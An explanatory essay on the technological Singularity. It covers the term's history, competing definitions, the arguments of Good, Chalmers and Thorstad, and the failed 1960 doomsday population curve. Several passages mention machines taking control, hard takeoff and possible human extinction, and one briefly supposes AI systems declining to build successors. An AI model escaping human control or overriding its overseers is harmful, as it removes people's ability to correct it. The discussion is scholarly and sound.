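# The technological Singularity: what the term means, whether it is plausible, and whether shared values must come first

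## What people mean by the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point, or short period, when technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a good guide. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence that helps build better artificial intelligence. But writers have used the word for several predictions that differ on what will happen and how anyone would notice. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the overview of a scholarly volume, gives the broadest definition, which is an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. The adoption of farming arguably fits that definition too, so most of the argument concerns narrower ones.

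AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, reports that people have used the term inconsistently. It also says the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the right goals, no longer uses it much. Because the term can refer to different predictions, nobody can answer whether the Singularity is plausible, or whether people must settle on values before it, without first specifying which prediction they mean.

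### The history of the word

The term entered the subject through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary memoir of a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years. Ulam first quotes von Neumann's worry that civilization might lose interest in abstract science. The next sentence recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam put only the worry in quotation marks and did not say which of the two men came up with the phrase. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, prints the remark as von Neumann's own statement, which the memoir does not establish. The remark does not mention thinking machines or give a date. The phrase comes from complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, where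 it means a point near which a function approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. Both men knew this meaning, but the memoir does not indicate that either intended it.

The idea that technology is accelerating towards a limit is older than the word "Singularity". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

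A separate line of thought started from machines. In 1951, Alan Turing argued that machine thinking, once begun, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists Turing's remark and, under 1959, a first version of the argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made famous a few years later.

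*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good gives no reason in this passage to think that each round of design would gain enough to keep the process going, and much of the later dispute about plausibility is over whether it would. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the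 twentieth century.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this condition. Danaylov's quotation and the one in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) both stop just before it. The placement of the condition matters for any argument about values, because Good made docility a condition for people to be able to stop inventing things, not for the explosion.

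Danaylov points out that Good never used the word Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, turned it into a name. He first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a writer, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

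Ten years later came the essay that most people cite. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines the event by its cause, the creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence, and describes four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that their human users count as superhuman;
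- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge wrote in his essay that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such entities drive progress, it will speed up and will include creating even more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, which is the mechanism Good described. He then restated the black hole comparison more plainly, calling the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

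For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", whereas he read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress that had become very fast. Without superhumanity, Vinge thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. His essay also describes how it would look if the Singularity never happened. Hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever woke up. Vinge called that future a golden age and also an end of progress.

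The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and changed its meaning from Vinge's event with one specific cause to a period identified by its speed of change. In the definition that Danaylov reproduces, the Singularity is a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expects it in the mid-2040s and, according to Fisher and Severini, pictures a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

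Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished "soft" and "hard" takeoffs by how long the transition takes. He cited Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff, which takes years and may leave people arguing about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Vinge found reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but thought it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one.

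### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Three more terms recur in nearly every version of the idea, and people often run them together.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is not AGI, because it can do nothing else. Fisher and Severini use the term without defining it too precisely and note that its definition is still debated. That lack of agreement is one reason people can disagree about whether a given AI system is AGI.

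Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open what the superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. The definition doesn't imply good values, though "general wisdom" may suggest them, because a system could know what people value without acting on that knowledge.

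Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that speeding up a dog's mind, by any amount, might not give it any human insight even after a thousand years of experience. He thought most speculation assumes the weak kind.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more in turn, with or without human involvement. It has begun once an AI system writes part of the software for its successor, even if people still choose every experiment. Recursive self-improvement need not be fast. If each generation is only slightly better at the work, or if the work gets harder as fast as the machines improve, progress can stay gradual for decades. An intelligence explosion is the more extreme case, in which AI speeds up AI progress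 so sharply that years of advances take months or less.

People can believe in a sudden transition without believing in a self-improvement loop, and vice versa, as some of the positions collected by AISafety.info show. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, long associated with explosive self-improvement, now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce big jumps in capability before any such loop begins. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, predicts a slow takeoff but still calls an intelligence explosion "very likely".

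### Three schools, and where they contradict each other

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. He belongs to one of the schools himself, but the classification has lasted, and Sandberg arrives at the same three main groupings.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. People therefore underestimate future change when they expect only about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI and other technologies will arrive.

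The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, but technology will soon improve on those brains and make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as that mind to know what it would do. In the same way, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

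The intelligence explosion school follows Good and includes Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements multiply and produce superintelligence before physical limits stop them.

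The three core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thinks they support one another, but the strong claims can't all be true. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099. The event horizon school must object that the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The intelligence explosion school must object that the old curve would no longer hold, because progress would run at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons. The strong claims of those two schools also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Anyone who predicts that the loop will rapidly produce superintelligence is forecasting what smarter-than-human minds will do, and the strong event horizon claim rules out such forecasts.

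Someone can consistently predict when superhuman intelligence will arrive and decline to predict what the world will be like afterward, as Vinge did in his 1993 essay. The inconsistency begins when someone says the future beyond that point can't be foreseen but still extrapolates the curve past it.

The strong event horizon claim is probably also too strong on its own terms. A spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet with some confidence on who will win. Someone who knows a player's goal can predict something about the result without predicting the steps, but it is unclear whether anyone would know that much about a superhuman mind. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), an early debate on this from an email list in which Vinge and Yudkowsky took part, begins with the question of whether humans could understand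 posthumans at all.

Danaylov disagrees with Yudkowsky's placement of Vinge and would count him equally among the intelligence explosion school. Vinge's 1993 essay supports this, since it describes both runaway growth in intelligence and a future that people cannot predict. Because one writer can make claims from more than one school, the schools are more useful for classifying claims than people.

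### The mathematical sense, and nine meanings

The word "singularity" was first used in mathematics, where a finite-time singularity occurs when a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a definite date. For example, suppose a quantity doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, with each interval half the length of the last. The intervals add up to four years, so the quantity has doubled infinitely many times by the end of the fourth year. By contrast, an exponential curve doubles at a constant interval, so it has a finite value on every date, however steep it becomes.

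The best-known curves in the popular literature therefore contain no singularity in the mathematician's sense. Kurzweil seems to have intended this. Sandberg recounts an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in which Kurzweil was willing to defend exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed too unlikely.

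Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the survey partly to clear up this confusion. Some critics had taken the name literally and dismissed the subject as physically impossible, although few if any writers consider infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception Sandberg could find was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory places an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Vinge likewise explained the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity breaks down, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

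A model can be useful even if it contains an infinity. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists read as marking the limits of the theory. Sandberg suggests reading a growth model the same way and expecting something it leaves out to become important near the date when it reaches infinity.

The survey lists nine meanings. Besides accelerating change, the prediction horizon, the intelligence explosion and infinite progress, it includes self-improving technology, the emergence of superintelligence, a phase transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and an inflexion point. Writers often combine several of these, and Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay does this. People also disagree about whether the Singularity would happen to one project or to the whole economy, and whether it would take seconds or generations.

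Some of the nine definitions differ widely. Under the inflexion-point definition, the Singularity is the moment when progress is fastest. Progress slows down afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of a runaway. D. J. LePoire tried fitting such a curve to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925, which would place the Singularity in physics about a century ago. Yudkowsky objects that this definition identifies a point on a curve without an argument for why the point matters or what would follow from reaching it.

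Superintelligence can emerge without accelerating progress. Sandberg shows this with a simple model in which human ability stays constant and machine ability grows linearly. Machines look hopeless for a long time because people are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own. Machine ability then passes through the fairly narrow human range and keeps growing. Vinge made the same point when he jokingly suggested "yes, but only briefly" as the answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

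Most of the formal models that Sandberg reviews predict rapid growth. He finds this unsurprising, because even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such equations, as does the assumption that minds can be copied like software. A convincing case would require showing that a realistic model also produces radical growth.

The table compares the main definitions. Few of these writers addressed every question in it, so some of the answers are inferences from their wording.

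| Definition | What would count as arrival | Could an observer tell? | Does it need superintelligence? | Are values part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential singularity, in Ulam's report | Human affairs cannot continue in their familiar form | Mostly in retrospect, since there is no threshold to check | No | No |
| Accelerating change, in Kurzweil's version | Change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life | Hard to date, because a smooth curve has no marked point | Fast change alone does not, but Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge | No. Kurzweil calls the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" |
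| Event horizon, in Vinge's version | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, and existing models of the future fail | The creation, perhaps. What comes after it, no | Yes, by any of four routes | No. Vinge counts human extinction among the possible results |
| Intelligence explosion, after Good | AI drives AI progress so hard that years of advances take months or less | Yes, if someone measures the rate of progress | Good starts from it. In the broader sense it comes later, if at all | No. Good's proviso about docility concerns control afterwards |
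| Emergence of superintelligence | An AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything exists | Probably, by testing it | Yes, by definition | No |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over from the present one | Mostly in retrospect | No, though a takeover by AI would be one case | No |
| Inflexion point | Technological growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Only some time afterwards | No | No |
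| Finite-time singularity | A modelled quantity reaches infinity | No. The model would fail first | No | No |

The column on observers is directly relevant to claims made in 2026 that the Singularity has already begun. Someone who means an intelligence explosion can cite measurements that others can check, but if they mean the onset of Kurzweil's period of rapid change, evidence from inside the period can hardly confirm or refute the claim.

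### Reliability, ethical alignment and shared values

Every entry in the table's last column is "no," yet people often say that ethical alignment has to come before the Singularity. People can mean three different things by "aligned" AI, and a single case is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system to rank patients waiting for a kidney. The system is reliable if it does what its operators ask within the scope they set, which here means applying their rule and using only the records they gave it access to. If the managers then tell it to move wealthy donors to the top of the list, a system that is only reliable will obey. Ethical alignment requires more than reliability. An ethically aligned system acts on morally acceptable values, so it would refuse to sell places in the queue.

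Someone still has to choose a fair rule. Under one rule, the kidney goes to the patient who stands to gain the most years of life, and under another, it goes to the patient who has waited longest. Decent people defend both. A system that follows either rule may be ethically aligned, but it acts on shared values only if people broadly agree that it should follow that rule. Engineers can test the system's reliability but cannot produce that agreement.

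### Three readings of "precondition"

The claim that ethical alignment is a precondition of the Singularity is also ambiguous, because "precondition" can be read in three ways. On the prudential reading, people ought to settle an AI's values before they let the process run. The philosopher David Chalmers came close to this view when, according to LessWrong's summary, he urged that the first such AIs have the correct values built in. On the causal reading, the Singularity can't be reached without ethical alignment, because something on the way there would fail. On the definitional reading, good values are part of what "Singularity" means, so a runaway process without them would not be one.

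The history of the term gives almost no support to the view that the Singularity is good by definition. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result and thought the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". In the 2005 talk, Vinge said that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic and asked how people might make the bad versions less likely, which would make no sense if only good versions counted as the Singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that a *controlled* intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously, a qualification they would not need if every intelligence explosion were good by definition.

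Anyone can reserve the word "Singularity" for a good outcome, which makes the definitional reading true by stipulation. That choice doesn't settle whether machines with bad values could set off an intelligence explosion, or whether people should agree on values before anyone tests this.

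## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences and left two of its steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
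4. Each new machine could in turn design a better one.
5. The machines actually do what they are able to do.
6. So machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 4 and 5 are the unstated ones. Chalmers (2010) gives the reasoning for step 4 in *The Singularity*. People designed the first such machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. But it designs better than people do, so it can design a machine better than any that people can, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

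This shows only that each machine improves on the last by some amount. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is more intelligent than the one before, but none exceeds the original maker's intelligence by more than about 21%. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this.

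### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers reformulated the argument using three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He concludes that there will be AI++.

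In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. The argument could therefore succeed even if progress from AI+ to AI++ took forty years, without an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of advances taking months.

Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The definition is narrower than "anything that prevents a Singularity" because that broader definition would make the conclusion trivially true. But Prinz (2013) pointed out that AI++ is still only as likely as the absence of defeaters allows. Chalmers considers motivation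 the most probable defeater, because people might decide against building such systems, or the systems might decline to build their successors. He also concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the systems never had the ability. This classification matters because, if a lack of chips or energy is a defeater, all the premises can be true even if no explosion ever happens.

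Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

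Chalmers's second premise depends on people reaching AI through an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since a perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. If the first AI comes from a method that can't be extended, Chalmers expects that AI to help people find one that can.

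*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that all machine learning is extendible. A language model learns to match the statistical patterns in its training data. The paper concludes that a model trained repeatedly on only its own output degenerates, but that methods with an external anchor behave differently. AI research normally has such an anchor, because a researcher can run a new training method and check whether the resulting system solves more problems. The result therefore casts doubt on self-improvement by a model that learns only from its own output, but much less on self-improvement by AI systems that do research.

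### The premise that carries the weight

Chalmers sets up the third premise as a chain of machines. δ is the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its creator's, say 1.1. If every machine can create a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, intelligence grows by a factor of at least δⁿ after n steps. At 10% a step, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the "most crucial assumption" in the argument and names three ways it could fail. Intelligence could have an upper limit not far above the human level. Returns could diminish, as in the series that stalls at 21%. Or intelligence and design ability could be poorly correlated. None of the 27 people who commented on the paper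 for a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* concentrated on this assumption.

The thesis has to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and in the example above for only 49 generations of it. However, Chalmers offers little positive evidence for it. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

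Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most detailed philosophical critique, raises two objections to the Turing example. First, it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't solve the problem, because Turing's machines may have had no design ability and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. Both objections seem right. The example makes the proportionality thesis imaginable for one generation but gives almost no support for it over the other 48.

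If gains in intelligence turn out to be limited, Chalmers falls back on gains in speed. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which AI systems design faster processors, run on them, and then design the next ones sooner. Such a speed explosion could happen without any gain in intelligence, and Chalmers thinks it would produce at least some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion if combined with a limited gain. This helps only if the work consists mostly of thinking, because even a much faster designer has to wait for a factory to make the processors.

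### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of an average human. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. With doubling every two years, it would take 20. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in under 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers claims of such rapid growth improbable from the start, so only very strong evidence could make them credible.

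The weight of that burden depends on which claim someone defends. The most direct reply is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They describe the hypothesis more modestly, as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They separate a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly and quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

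Thorstad allows for this, writing that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His four remaining objections are therefore worth testing separately against growth by many orders of magnitude and against a burst of fast progress that later slows down.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

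That is hard to deny, but progress still speeds up if research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. In the semiconductor case, at one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the effort needed for each doubling rose only eighteen-fold. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers, but they might increase the number of AI researchers, which run on chips. If that number grew even roughly in line with chip performance, it would easily outpace the rise in difficulty. Whether research on AI software behaves like research on semiconductors is an empirical question, and economists' estimates vary widely.

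Thorstad uses the same history more successfully against Bostrom, who says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (design effort, weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence). Bostrom's 18-month explosion requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. To motivate this, he supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. But effort on chips was far from constant, so the historical record suggests that recalcitrance rises. This removes the support for Bostrom's particular curve, although effort could still grow faster than recalcitrance.

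One slow step, or bottleneck, can hold back an entire process. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't be sped up, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Thorstad expects self-improvement to face many bottlenecks, from mining materials to building chip plants, and he doubts that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which surveys criticisms of the intelligence explosion, also mentions recent work on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent very rapid growth.

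The objection is strong against endless growth, but its strength against a shorter burst depends on how much of AI research can't be sped up in this way. If nine tenths of the research could be, progress could become up to ten times faster, fitting five years of progress into six months, which counts as an intelligence explosion. If only half could be, progress would at most double in speed, which few people would call an explosion.

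**Physical limits.** Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits would overheat if more energy passed through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits of this kind. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite growth but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. Both could be right, since the limit may be far above the human level. Neither philosopher can say where growth would begin to slow. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of AI+, but he gives no figures.

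**More computing doesn't mean proportionally more intelligence.** Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years.

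Part of this gap comes from the choice of scale. Skill at chess and Go is usually stated as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in odds. Chalmers warns more generally that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, so it is better to ask how much research the systems get done.

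Extra computing power can also be used to run more AI researchers instead of smarter ones. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. A commenter on their announcement of the paper objected that running two copies of a system is not like hiring two people with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, an imaginary researcher who is one of the best at a leading laboratory, could work on different problems, retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker ones. The commenter accepted that a few copies might raise output in proportion, but predicted that a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which every copy shared her blind spots. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how many copies could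 be added before returns diminish, which experiments could help to answer.

### Intelligence as many abilities

An older objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing. People are good at different things, and a single score may not mean much even for humans, let alone for machines. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised similar doubts in 2016. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the measurement of intelligence among his arguments, along with the question of why the human level should be a special threshold. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six of Walsh's arguments and reached similar conclusions, but gave more weight to the possibility that the Singularity will happen.

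Chalmers shows that the argument does not need general intelligence. It needs one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, where an increase in the ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create systems that have it. People must also be able to create systems that exceed them in that ability. If both conditions hold, the ability will explode unless a defeater prevents it, even if nothing deserves the name "intelligence". Ability at AI research is the most direct candidate, since it is by definition the ability to make better AI.

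This also answers Walsh's question about the human level. The loop can begin once a system can improve on itself or its successors, and Chalmers allows that this could in principle happen while the system is well below human level in general ability. For example, a system might do excellent AI research but be unable to run a school or comfort a grieving person.

This reply narrows the conclusion, however, because an explosion in one ability matters to most people only if it brings others with it, such as the ability to do science, wage war or make peace. Chalmers calls the extent of this correlation a substantive open question. He adds that a system that lacks an ability might still be able to create systems that have it. For example, an AI that is brilliant at programming but poor at biology might build another that is good at biology. Until something like that happens, runaway progress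 in AI research would be an intelligence explosion but would not produce superintelligence.

AI research also requires several abilities, including writing code, choosing which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is wrong. If a system improved quickly at coding but hardly at all at the other two, those two would soon limit its progress. The objection that intelligence is many-sided is more useful when restated as a claim about bottlenecks, because researchers can look for the ability that is improving slowly.

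### Fast AI and a slow economy

Some sceptics accept that AI could improve quickly but deny that the world would change as fast. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and institutions take time to adopt inventions. An AI system might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, for instance, but patients would still have to take it for months or years before anyone knew whether it was safe.

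*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people who expect self-improving AI to make society unrecognisable very quickly are imagining that the whole economy improves itself and that every physical and human constraint disappears. It predicts much better robots in the coming years but describes removing humans entirely from the physical and digital economy as a very high bar.

This argument is a serious objection to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity and to the idea Ulam reported, since both require human life to change. It has little force against an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about the pace of AI progress, or against the emergence of superintelligence, which could happen inside one company while most offices carried on as before. It would count against an intelligence explosion only where the loop of AI self-improvement has to wait for slower work in the rest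 of the economy, such as building power stations and chip factories.

The historical comparison is also weaker for the most capable systems, because an AI better than people at planning and persuasion might well help businesses adopt it, whereas electricity couldn't help factory owners reorganise their factories around it. Even such an AI couldn't shorten the months that a patient has to take a drug.

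### What has to be measured

Argument alone can establish that an intelligence explosion is a coherent possibility. Nobody has shown that the idea contradicts itself or breaks a law of physics, provided that "explosion" doesn't mean growth to infinity. Nor has anybody shown by argument that one is likely. The disagreements described above come down to quantities:

- how much more research gets done as AI systems become more capable or more numerous;
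- how quickly the next improvement gets harder to find;
- what share of AI research can't be sped up, whether because of experiments, scarce chips or abilities the systems lack;
- how far gains in AI research bring gains in other abilities;
- the generation time, meaning how long one round of the loop takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a neglected quantity and argues that growth can't approach infinity at a definite date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero.

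## Evidence from long-run growth curves

Those quantities are hard to measure, so some researchers have instead found the curve that a long historical record follows and extended it. The best-known attempt is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a short paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published in *Science* in November 1960. Their formula had a finite-time singularity on that day, when the number of people on Earth would become infinite. The day has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

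### The doomsday equation

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the curve that ran closest to them. They arrived at

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that halving the years left roughly doubles the population, so the doublings come faster and faster as the date approaches. The typical gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7%. The authors also worked out that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

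At the start of 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The same steps for 2020, with 6.87 years left, give 26.6 billion.

| Start of year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
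| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the forecast was close and, if anything, too low. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. Population then fell behind as the curve steepened. A later blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, dates the divergence to around 2000. By 2020 the formula gave 3.4 times the actual population. For the day before doomsday it gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land.

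The gap in the table between the predicted and actual populations refutes the formula. The uneventful passing of Friday 13 November doesn't refute it by itself, because the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Moving the date to the late end of that margin, in 2032, and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number.

### Why the curve fitted, and what broke it

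Von Foerster and his co-authors had a loose explanation for their curve. Crowded animals compete, but people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into an economic model. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, separates the model's two assumptions.

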